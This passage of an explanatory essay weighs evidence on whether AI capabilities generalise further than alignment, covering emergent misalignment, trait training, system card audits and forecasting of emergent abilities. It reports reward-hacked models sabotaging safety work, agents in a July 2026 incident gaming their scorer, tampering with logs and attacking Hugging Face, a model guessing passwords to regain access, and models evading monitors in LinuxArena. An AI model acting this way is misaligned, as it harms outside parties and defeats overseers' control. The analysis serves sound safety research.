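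In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, however, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that narrow fine-tuning affected a model's answers to some evaluation questions much more than others. They varied the learning schedule to look for a model that fitted the narrow training data equally well but behaved better outside it, and found no strong example. The model's internal activity on each evaluation question before fine-tuning could partly predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. If this holds for leading models, developers could estimate where fine-tuning is likely to do damage before they start it.

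Emergent misalignment is evidence that trained conduct can spread beyond the situations in which a model learned it, which gives optimists some reason to hope that good conduct will spread too. Pessimists can reply that a modest amount of contrary training overrode the model's earlier good conduct, which fits Soares's description of alignment properties as shallow. But these models did not become more capable. They competently generalised the bad behaviour they were taught, and the one that gave bad medical advice became less useful as a doctor.

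### Misconduct learned from flawed rewards

In the experiments on code and medical advice, researchers supplied the examples of misconduct, but a model can also discover misconduct without being shown it. In reward hacking, a system earns a high score without doing the task that the score should measure, for example by tampering with the test its program has to pass. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave models factual information about reward hacks in pretraining, then trained them with reinforcement learning in environments with exploitable flaws.

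The models reliably learned to exploit the flaws. At about the same point in training, they began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety work. Cheating on a programming task does not require sabotaging research, so the models seem to have generalised from the rewarded cheating to other misbehaviour. Jagadeesh and colleagues take the timing as further support for the view that such training shifts a model's behaviour as a whole.

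This study comes closer to Soares's scenario than the experiments with bad code or bad advice, because the models behaved worse as they gained a real skill at finding exploits. It is still far from a sharp left turn, because the environments rewarded cheating and the researchers had told the models how reward hacks work. Evidence for Claim 2, that alignment techniques fail as capabilities generalise, would be much stronger if models deteriorated in the same way while learning to program well in environments that didn't reward cheating.

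MacDiarmid and colleagues also reduced the spread with a form of inoculation prompting. If rewording the training prompts weakens the effect, learning to find exploits need not corrupt a model by itself, and what the training implies about cheating matters too. Developers might therefore limit the damage even where they cannot remove every flaw from their environments. They cannot rely on this indefinitely, because a more capable model may find exploits they did not anticipate and so did not mention in a prompt.

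### Training good conduct and testing how far it spreads

Jagadeesh and colleagues asked whether good conduct can spread in the same way as bad. They chose 15 traits, including honesty, fairness, caution about irreversible harm and corrigibility (openness to correction). They had a language model write realistic conversations that tested each trait in 12 fields, such as law, education and engineering. One conversation tested caution by asking how to introduce a risky software update in stages. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response, and they used reinforcement learning to reward the model being trained for meeting them.

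The researchers trained two versions of the same starting model with equal compute. The first received only standard reinforcement learning data. The second received the same mix with 5% replaced by conversations about the traits. They then ran both models on 53 alignment, safety and health tests built independently of the training data. The model with the trait training did better on 44 tests, and by 9.1 percentage points on average across all 53. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and 3 of the declines were statistically significant.

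Its capability scores did not fall either:

| Test | Standard training | With 5% beneficial-trait data |
|---|---|---|
| The trained traits, in new conversations | 0.406 | 0.607 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 0.715 | 0.762 |
| Competition mathematics (HMMT) | 0.662 | 0.710 |
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro) | 0.234 | 0.305 |
| Following instructions | 0.164 | 0.176 |

The gains in mathematics and in following instructions could be due to chance, but those in science and software engineering are unlikely to be. This result bears on the argument that good character lowers a model's score and that training therefore discourages it, since any such reduction was too small to detect here.

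The model might have improved only because the tests resembled its new training data. To check this, the researchers trained another version in which the 5% consisted entirely of health conversations, and tested it on other subjects. It did better on 17 of 19 tests. On one, which checks whether a model cheats when given impossible programming tasks, its score rose from 0.136 to 0.400, a large gain but still a poor score. The improvement on the general misalignment test, from 0.840 to 0.877, was small enough to be chance. When the researchers instead left out all conversations about health and science, the model still improved on health tests.

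They also trained with the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. This produced no significant improvement on ten representative tests, whereas rewarding the traits improved seven. The effect therefore came from what the training rewarded rather than from the conversations alone.

A model can look better aligned because it refuses more requests. The trait-trained model's refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. When the researchers compared only the cases that both models had answered, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests. It might also have learned to recognise when it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and to behave well in those cases. On 16 tests that used data from real use, it did better on 14, but the average gain was only 3.6 percentage points.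 This gain was smaller than on the other tests, so evaluation awareness could explain part of the improvement there.

The result most relevant to Soares's argument comes from an attempt to undo the training, in which the researchers told both models to play a harmful medical adviser. The standard model's average score on five health and mental health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, a loss of almost two thirds. The trait-trained model's score fell from 0.455 to about 0.336, a loss of roughly a quarter. Instructions to play a helpful adviser raised both models' scores by similar amounts, so the trait-trained model had not just become harder to steer.

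Jagadeesh and colleagues also fine-tuned the trait-trained model on the bad medical advice. Its scores on the three tests outside health fell by 0.07 to 0.16, compared with 0.27 to 0.46 for the earlier model. But the earlier model had received no reinforcement learning of this kind, so a long run of ordinary reinforcement learning might have given some of the same protection. The researchers call this evidence preliminary.

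These results favour the view that alignment can generalise well, since the conduct spread to new subjects and new kinds of failure. But the model's capability stayed nearly the same, and Soares predicts trouble when capability rises sharply. No experiment here gave a trained model a large new skill or a lasting memory and then checked whether it stayed honest. The bad medical advice pushed directly against the training, which is a different kind of pressure from a large gain in capability.

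### Capability and conduct from one model to the next

Developers now publish enough test results to compare how fast models grow more capable with how their conduct changes. Jagadeesh and colleagues scored several released OpenAI models on the beneficial traits, and the scores improved from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.5 Thinking. Recent models remained relatively weak on corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, which is the property Soares expects a capable system to lose.

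An average of such scores can mislead because alignment tests agree poorly with one another. Across OpenAI's models, the mean rank correlation between pairs of tests was 0.107, where 1 means that two tests rank the models identically and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. This is higher than chance would produce, but a model's honesty score is still a poor predictor of its score on a test of cheating. A finding that "alignment" kept pace with capability may therefore hold for one property but not another.

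Anthropic combines scores on many capability tests into a single index, and also runs an automated audit of each model's behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, describes that model as substantially more capable than Claude Opus 4.8 and as the company's best aligned to date on the audit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 followed on 1 September. These are two versions of one model, with stronger safeguards on Fable. The September card recalculates the index for the earlier models:

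| Model | Capability index, with 95% range | Misaligned behaviour in the audit | Misalignment risk rating at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 159.5 (156.3–165.5) | More than Mythos 5.1 | Very low |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160.7 (157.4–167.1) | Least of the three | Very low |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 162.0 (158.2–169.0) | Slightly more than Opus 5 | Low |

The differences in capability are well within the margins of error. The audit results were mixed, both overall and in detail. Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation more readily than Opus 5, and was less honest under pressure than other recent models. But it was less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints or to claim falsely that it had finished a task. These results don't fit a steady loss of alignment as capability grows, though three models of similar capability provide little evidence about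 the trend. The much larger jump in capability from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 came with better conduct.

The risk ratings in the last column cover something different from the other columns. For Opus 5, Anthropic rated the risk that misaligned actions by its models would substantially enable significantly harmful outcomes. In its earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic called this sabotage risk, excluded cases where intentional human misuse is central, and rated the risk very low but not negligible. These ratings are judgements that draw on how a model behaves, what it could do unobserved, how people use it, and how well the company monitors it. Nobody has measured how often catastrophes occur, and "low" does not stand for a particular probability.

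A model can therefore behave better and still be rated riskier. Opus 5 had the best audit results so far, but Anthropic rated its risk higher than that of models released before Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). Likewise, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the risk as very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. If a new model misbehaves half as often per task as the old one, but people trust it with ten times as many sensitive tasks, there will be five times as many incidents.

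Anthropic raised the rating from "very low" to "low" in its August 2026 risk report because disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain, though it believed its arguments probably still supported "very low". Its risk reports cover all its current models, so the rating rose for models whose weights had not changed. The same uncertainty probably explains the "low" rating of Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. The change in rating from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is not a measured decline in alignment.

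More worryingly, Mythos 5.1 was better than Mythos Preview at avoiding detection in LinuxArena, where testers ask a model to carry out a hidden side task while another model monitors it. Mythos 5.1 succeeded undetected in 22% of attempts without extended reasoning and 13.9% with it, 1.6 to 2.1 times Mythos Preview's rate. Anthropic had meanwhile adopted a stronger monitor, and concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not significantly better at undermining its current oversight than Mythos Preview had been at release. The test measures capability, since the model is following instructions. But if this capability grows while conduct stays the same, developers depend more on that conduct being sound and are less likely to find out if it isn't.

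Behaviour in actual use provides a partial check. Anthropic's monitoring found that Opus 5 tried to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions monitored. In one case, an earlier snapshot of the model was accidentally logged out of a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Because the purpose of such acts was to finish the user's task, Anthropic did not regard them as a significant risk. However, they show a model treating restrictions as obstacles to its work, an early form of the behaviour that instrumental convergence predicts.

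Anthropic's tests also have a known weakness. Opus 5 showed a raised awareness of being evaluated, although less than some other recent models. The company tried to limit the problem by testing the model with real code and real working sessions, and thought the awareness was unlikely to have significantly undermined its conclusions.

### The agent incident of July 2026

Most tests of conduct give a single model a short task. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents worked for several days on an evaluation of hacking skill and did serious harm outside it by coordinating an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives an outside account of their conduct in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research,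 an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's premises for six days in total.

In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated without authorisation between 7 and 13 July, although OpenAI had placed them in separate, supposedly isolated environments. Within four hours the agents had a way to cheat on every task in the evaluation. They then spent days working together to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. According to METR, about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently mainly to understand how the scoring program worked.

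The agents showed considerable skill in a situation nobody had designed for them. They divided up a research effort, shared results and kept going for days. Their restraint carried over much less well. More than half joined the attack, though some did not, and at least one refused after concluding that another agent's activity was malicious. The incident fits the claim that capabilities generalise further than alignment, and it does so better than any of the laboratory experiments because people outside the test suffered the consequences.

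Training may still have taught the agents the wrong thing. If reinforcement learning had often rewarded high scores regardless of how the agents obtained them, their conduct would resemble that of Anthropic's reward-hacking models on a larger scale. A reader of a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence suggested a simpler explanation, that a system trying very hard to complete its task will find communication, concealment and influence over the evaluator useful. Such a system needs no ambition beyond the task, just as the helpdesk model in the earlier example needs only the goal of closing tickets. The post's author, one of the investigators, took a graver view and called the incident "a major warning shot".

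The agents' conduct on this task also does not show how much the task's length mattered, because there were many agents, they had found a way to communicate, and the evaluation itself called for hacking. Separating these factors would require testing the same model on short and long versions of a task, alone and in groups, with and without flaws in the scoring. The published accounts do not establish that the agents had recently gained some general ability that made their earlier training fail, either. OpenAI intervened only after the attack, when it contained the agents. It later paused some of its training and shelved the planned release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

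METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish whether particular reinforcement learning runs strengthened the misconduct, whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether the behaviour emerged suddenly or unexpectedly. It acknowledges that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. If investigators traced the misconduct to flawed rewards, developers would know what to repair. If they found that it appeared suddenly as the models became more capable, without any such fault in training, that would be much closer to what Soares predicted.

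## Whether capability jumps are sudden and can be foreseen

An ability can seem to arrive suddenly in several ways. A larger model may do something that smaller models of the same design could not, and developers would have to look for warning signs in the smaller models. A single model may gain an ability over a short stretch of its training, and developers would have to look for signs in earlier checkpoints. People may also find a prompt or tool that makes a finished model do something new without any change to its weights. To foresee this, developers would need better ways of drawing out existing abilities. Most of the research concerns jumps between models of different sizes.

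### Abilities that appeared only in larger models

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph of test scores against training compute, the score for such an ability stays near the level of random guessing over a wide range, then climbs well above it. Several of the paper's examples came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. One covers adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on it over several orders of magnitude of compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10²³ FLOP. Scores for unscrambling words and for answering questions in Persian rose at around the same model sizes.

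Experts can also draw the wrong conclusion when scores don't improve as models grow. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, trained with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, later succeeded without the changes they had proposed. A developer could make the same mistake by treating flat scores as proof that a dangerous ability is out of reach.

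Better training data can lower the compute at which an ability appears. Wei and colleagues also describe a method of training models to follow instructions that helped only at around 100 billion weights and worsened the performance of models with 8 billion or fewer. Other researchers soon made it work in smaller models of a different design. A rule that halted training at the compute where an ability first appeared could therefore stop the next model only after it had gained that ability.

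### How all-or-nothing scoring creates jumps

Suppose a task has 20 steps and an answer counts only if every step is right. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it succeeds with probability p²⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of steps right | Complete answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 1% |
| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% |

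Someone who counted only complete answers would conclude that the ability was absent in the first model and appeared rapidly afterwards, but marking each step would show gradual improvement.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many claimed jumps result from the choice of scoring rule. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench appeared under two rules. One gives credit only if the whole output matches the target, and the other only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. When the researchers instead counted the tokens they would have to change to correct GPT-3's arithmetic, its improvement was steady. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when they used the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer. They also produced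 apparent jumps in image-processing networks that improved smoothly with size, by scoring them against a strict pass mark.

Small tests make the problem worse. A model that gets 80% of steps right should complete about 1.2% of 20-step tasks, so it has a 56% chance of failing every task in a 50-task test. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic problems, every GPT-3 model they tested scored above chance. They claim that researchers' choices produced some of the reported cases of sudden gains, but not that language models never gain abilities suddenly.

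The last column of the table still matters in practice. If the 20 steps are stages of an attack on a computer network, a rise from 1% to 36% makes the model more dangerous, even though accuracy per step rose only from 80% to 95%. A developer who knows how accuracy per step is improving can calculate when complete attacks will become likely, but only if someone has divided the task into steps and scored them separately. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which real errors are not. A model that notices and repairs its mistakes will do better than the figures in the table, and one that lacks a single essential skill will do worse, as in the capability overhang described earlier.

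### Jumps that better scoring does not remove

Some jumps in capability remain even with continuous scores, which can rise by any amount. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) scored models by the probability they gave to the correct answer. They still found a sharp upturn on both MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), likewise concludes that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but not others.

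Chance explains some of the remaining jumps. A training run's random starting weights and the order of its data depend on a number called the seed. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports an experiment in which many small models learned addition and were then tested on longer numbers. At many model sizes, the results fell into a high cluster and a low one, depending on the seed. A researcher comparing models of different sizes would see smooth progress if they all came from the same cluster, but a jump if the smaller model came from the low cluster and the larger one from the high cluster.

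Suppose successful models score 90% and unsuccessful ones 5%, and the share of successful models rises from 20% at one size to 60% at the next. The average score then rises from 22% to 56%. A developer who trains only one model of each size doesn't see these averages, and has a 48% chance of seeing the score jump from 5% to 90%. Even if the developer knew the trend exactly, they could predict only the probability that the next model will have the ability.

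Jumps also occur within a single training run. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared ten seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of small open models with many public checkpoints. The sizes ranged from 14 million to 410 million weights. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Every model at the two largest sizes learned to do this, while some smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied with the seed.

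The probability of the correct next token stayed very small and then rose abruptly between one checkpoint and the next. Strict pass/fail scoring can't have produced this jump, because the researchers measured the probability itself. They also found a matching change in the network's attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens the model draws on at each point. When they copied a few of these patterns from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, the earlier one gained most of the performance it had lacked.

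The experiment used small models and simple tasks, so it does not show that a complex skill such as planning a cyberattack would appear suddenly. A skill that combines hundreds of small abilities, each learned at a different time, could improve quite smoothly. The experiment also does not rule out an earlier warning, since a probability can grow a thousandfold, from one in a million to one in a thousand, while still being very small.

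### Tracking a behaviour before a model shows it

In a 2022 post on seeing sharp left turns coming, Perez and Nanda discussed seven BIG-Bench tasks on which scores had turned sharply upwards. On the same tasks, the log-likelihood of the correct answer (the logarithm of the probability the model gives it) had improved smoothly. They suggested that developers look for similar smooth growth in worrying behaviours, such as seeking power, by measuring the log-likelihood of those behaviours.

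Suppose the probability that a model gives a certain deceptive answer rises tenfold with each larger model:

| Model | Probability of the answer | Logarithm (base 10) | Chance of seeing it in 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.000001 | −6 | 0.1% |
| B | 0.00001 | −5 | 1% |
| C | 0.0001 | −4 | 10% |
| D | 0.001 | −3 | 63% |

Developers who only read samples would probably notice nothing until model D. If they also tracked the logarithm, which rises by one unit with each model, they could see the trend by model B or C and start testing ways to reverse it while the behaviour was still extremely rare.

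In a later clarification, Perez and Nanda wrote that the trend might show whether a behaviour will eventually appear, but not exactly when. They saw it as a way to persuade people that further scaling could be dangerous and to help researchers choose which failures to study. They acknowledged that it does not give a concrete point at which to stop. A developer could therefore use a rising trend as a reason to test more carefully, but would need something else to decide when to halt training.

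One commenter objected that Perez and Nanda had picked tasks that jumped and shown that their log-likelihoods were smooth, without checking the tasks that never jumped. If log-likelihoods on those tasks rise smoothly too, a smooth rise does not show that an ability is about to appear. The commenter also asked which point on the smooth curve would signal the jump. Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer improved in small models whose scores stayed near chance, but this did not let them predict the scale at which the scores would rise.

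Forecasting is also difficult because correct and wrong answers can become more probable together. In one of Wei and colleagues' examples, the log-probabilities of both rose slowly and separated only at a little over 10²² FLOP. Both rose, they explained, because larger models give fewer extremely small probabilities. If a model's probability for the correct option rises from 0.1% to 2% while its probability for a wrong one rises from 0.2% to 4%, the log-likelihood of the correct answer has improved greatly, but the wrong answer is still more probable. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* that accurately forecasting multiple-choice scores requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong options too.

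The same applies to worrying behaviour. A coherent plan to deceive someone may become more probable because the model writes everything more coherently. Comparing the plan's probability with that of an equally coherent honest reply would partly correct for this, but it would not show when the model starts to act on such plans.

Some internal changes also barely show in the overall loss. If a new ability affects one token in 1,000 and lowers the loss on those tokens from 5 to 1, the average loss falls by 0.004. Anthropic researchers had found a real case in which networks abruptly learned to continue repeated text while the overall loss curve stayed almost smooth. Nanda, who had studied sudden changes in small networks, expected such changes to matter a great deal despite the post's argument.

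A developer who measured the loss on the affected tokens alone would see the change, but would need to know in advance which tokens those were. They are easy to identify for a sum with one correct answer, but much harder for an ability such as hacking a chip's firmware, which a model could demonstrate in many ways. One suggestion in the discussion was to watch for a worrying behaviour that grows steadily more probable as models get larger and then becomes less so, since this reversal might mean that the larger model has started to hide it. But successful safety training would produce the same reversal, so developers could not tell from the curve which had happened.

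One defender of the post replied that where a jump occurs should depend on measurable things, including how the test defines success, how long the answers are and how widely the model's probabilities vary. He proposed hiding large models' results from a forecaster, who would try to predict them from the results of smaller models. Researchers have since run similar tests.

### Bringing an ability forward by fine-tuning

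Snell and colleagues asked whether someone with access only to models that score at chance on a task could predict when larger models would do better. Fine-tuning on examples of a task lets weaker models show the ability, and more examples let even weaker models show it. The researchers therefore fine-tuned weak models on different numbers of examples, measured how capable a model had to be to show the ability in each case, and extrapolated to predict when it would appear in models given only a few examples in their prompt.

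They describe a model's test score by

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score from guessing and A is how fast the score rises once the ability appears. E is the loss at which that happens. Since stronger models have lower losses, the score stays at B until L falls below E. Fine-tuning on D examples raises E, so weaker models reach it, according to

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

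The researchers fit the constants to their results and then set D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt.

They fitted the formulas to checkpoints of an open model with 3 billion weights, then checked the predictions against models with 7 billion and 13 billion. Predictions for all four tests fell within 0.1 of the true value of E, the margin they had set for success. They also removed the strongest checkpoints to see how early the method worked. The predictions remained successful with these gaps between the compute of the strongest model used for fitting and that of the first model with the ability:

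| Test | How far ahead, in training compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU (academic and professional subjects) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

If each new model used four times as much compute as the last, the method would give warning about one model ahead for MMLU and less than that for CommonsenseQA. An error of 0.1 in the loss can also correspond to a large difference in model size. Snell and colleagues tried the method on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, where Meta's largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion weights, solved only 0.16%. They predicted that the ability would appear at a loss about 0.15 lower, which they estimated would take about 325 billion weights (range 250 billion to 500 billion), nearly five times as many as the 70-billion model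 has. They could not check the forecast because they had no larger Llama 2 model.

Developers can forecast an ability much further ahead once smaller models show some of it. Snell and colleagues cite OpenAI, which forecast scores on such abilities from models that used 1,000 times less compute. When smaller models don't yet show the ability, Snell and colleagues fine-tune them on examples of it. To forecast a dangerous ability this way, a developer would have to teach it to a small model. Fine-tuning may also give less warning about an AI agent's work, which combines many skills that a narrow set of examples would not cover.

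### Predicting complex abilities from simple tests

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, did not train new models but compared the scores of 77 existing open models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. Three numbers per model captured about 97% of the variation in these scores, and the first, a kind of general ability, captured nearly 80%. Within each family, general ability rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute.

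The researchers then used the three numbers to predict scores on harder tasks:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = b₁s₁ + b₂s₂ + b₃s₃ + a

The s's are the model's three numbers, and the researchers fit the b's and a to data. A steady rise in the right-hand side can look like a jump in the score. If the right-hand side goes from −4 to −2, 0 and 2 over four models, their scores are about 2%, 12%, 50% and 88%. On a graph with only a few models spread over an enormous range of compute, the ability could look as if it appeared suddenly.

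Ruan and colleagues usually fitted the formula to 47 models that used no more compute than Llama 2 7B, which has 7 billion weights, and tested it on 30 stronger ones. It accurately predicted performance on tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Predictions from training compute alone had much larger errors. The researchers published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models. The predictions stayed accurate even for Llama 3.1 405B, which has about 58 times as many weights as Llama 2 7B.

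The same approach also accurately predicted GPT-4's scores on two sets of tasks for AI agents, using results from models weaker than GPT-3.5. Programming scores were especially useful predictors.

The forecasts extend to much stronger models, but they require those models' scores on the simple tests, so they predict how an existing model will do on a harder test. To forecast the abilities of a model that does not yet exist, a developer would first have to predict its simple-test scores from compute, and errors in that prediction would carry through to the result. The method could still be useful during training, because simple tests of a checkpoint might show that it has probably gained an ability that is slow or dangerous to test directly.

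The formulas also assume that stronger models will continue along the same curve. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that researchers have no theory for predicting which tasks larger models of the same kind will be able to do and which require a qualitative change inside the network. The forecast could fail when such a change occurs, which is also when Soares expects the sharp left turn.

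*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), a preprint by a single researcher, reports forecasts of jumps within a training run for tiny networks that learned to continue repeated sequences. A change inside each network typically gave 975 training steps of warning, or about 15% of the run, whereas the training loss gave only 50 steps. But in an artificial language designed to defeat the method, the same change appeared in all ten networks that could not learn the ability. Howe could rule out these false alarms only by also requiring a second sign. The method depends on knowing how the ability forms, which nobody yet knows for planning or deception in a leading model.

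### Forecasting rare behaviour in one model

A behaviour may also seem to appear suddenly because a model is handling far more requests than its developers ever tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way for developers to predict such cases. For each test query they measured the probability that it produces the behaviour, even if the model never did so in an ordinary test. They then estimated how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries, n:

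−ln p(n) = c × n^(−k)

Suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries works one time in a million and the most dangerous of 1,000 works one time in 10,000. The formula then predicts about one time in 460 for the most dangerous of 10,000 queries, and about one in 60 for the most dangerous of 100,000.

The researchers tested this with requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, which included forecasts for almost 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested, 72% were that close. The average error across those settings was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some forecasts must have missed by a factor of thousands. Many of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute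 errors were below 0.02. The method underestimated the true risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

Anthropic's summary of the research, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, also describes forecasts of choices that suggest a desire for power or self-preservation, such as whether a model would create new policies for an organisation or analyse its existing ones. The average error in the predicted probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The errors were 0.14 and 0.18 respectively when no test prompt had made the misaligned choice more likely than not, which is when a warning would be most useful. The tests used multiple-choice questions, and a model may behave differently when it can act freely.

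These forecasts all concern how the same model will behave over more queries, so they do not predict what a larger model or a later checkpoint will do. They also depend on future queries resembling those in the test, but attackers change their methods when the first ones fail. Developers could repeat the measurement on successive checkpoints to see whether a rare behaviour was becoming more common. This would extend Perez and Nanda's proposal from a few chosen examples to a wide range of prompts, but Jones and colleagues did not test it.

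### Jumps from new prompts and tools

Scores can also stay flat as models grow because the prompt is poor. A commenter on Perez and Nanda's post cited tests of PaLM on a BIG-Bench task called Web of Lies, in which a model must work out who is telling the truth. With an ordinary prompt, models of every size scored about 50%, which is chance. With a prompt that led the same models to reason step by step, and no further training, scores rose with model size from about 45% to nearly 100%. Someone who had tracked only the scores from the ordinary prompt would have expected the largest model to do no better than guessing.

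New techniques may help only models above a certain size. Wei and colleagues report that step-by-step prompting began to outperform ordinary prompting at about 10²³ FLOP of training compute, so early trials on smaller models would have made the technique look useless. Ruan and colleagues could use its effect on weaker models to predict how much it would help stronger ones with GSM8K's mathematics problems. But developers can't make such forecasts for a technique that nobody has invented yet. The same is true of new tools. A program that lets a model run and correct its own code, for example, could suddenly make a model more capable months after it finished training.

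## Measuring capability growth and deciding when to stop

Because forecasts of particular abilities are still rough, a developer who wants to halt training in time has to keep measuring the model's capabilities during training. The developer also needs a stopping rule, set in advance, that states which measurement will halt the run. Otherwise people would have to decide late in an expensive run what counts as too capable, when they have most reason to want the run finished.

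### Scales of capability

Raw compute is the easiest quantity to track, but it doesn't account for better methods. Effective compute includes their effect by expressing a model's ability as the compute that older methods would have needed to produce it. Suppose a developer's old training method would have needed 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach a certain loss, and a new method reaches it with 10²⁵ FLOP. The new model's effective compute is then 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, four times its actual compute.

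Anthropic (2023) used this quantity in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, and proposed to track it through measures such as loss on a test set. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic planned to use a weighted collection of datasets on subjects relevant to dangerous abilities, such as programming and science, but called the method an open research question. The choice of datasets matters because a new technique can help with one subject far more than another. If a technique improved a model's mathematics as much as a 16-fold increase in compute would, but its biology only as much as a doubling would, any single figure would be wrong for at least one of the two subjects.

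Benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models, provide another scale. A hard benchmark cannot distinguish between weak models and an easy one cannot distinguish between strong ones, so a long record of growth has to combine many of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with the formula

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when C equals D. On a benchmark with a = 2 and D = 2, GPT-4, whose estimated capability is 1.60, would score 31%, and GPT-5, at 2.65, would score 79%. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and the research group Epoch AI, fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They could then compare models that had never taken the same test. Although they used no information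 about dates or compute in the fit, the capability of the leading models rose in a fairly straight line, by about 0.55 units a year.

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses a different numerical scale. GPT-4 scored about 126 and GPT-5 scored 150. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports a score of 167 for OpenAI's newest released model.

An index like this reduces each model to one number, so it can miss the growth that most worries a developer. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse than predicted on one that used images. A model could gain a dangerous skill in virology while the index barely moved, especially if no benchmark in the index tested that skill. Developers may also train their models for the benchmarks they publish. Estimated capabilities were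 0.12 units higher on such benchmarks than on others, though this difference could be due to chance.

METR's time horizon is easier to interpret. It is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates explained about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. By their formula, a year's progress at the frontier multiplies the horizon by about 7.6, doubling it about every four months.

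However, the best models are now too capable for METR's tasks to measure reliably. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and called measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In June, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored cheating. That is about a 25-fold difference, or 4.6 doublings, which would take about a year and a half at the recent pace of progress. A developer could not use such an uncertain measurement to decide when to halt training.

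### Detecting an acceleration

Comparing the recent rate of capability growth with the earlier rate can show whether growth is speeding up. Ho and colleagues tested this on simulated data in which models suddenly began to improve twice as fast. A typical simulation had about 60 new models a year, each tested on a quarter of 30 benchmarks. The researchers' program estimated each model's capability from the scores alone, fitted two joined straight lines to the leading models, and raised an alarm if the second line was sufficiently steeper than the first.

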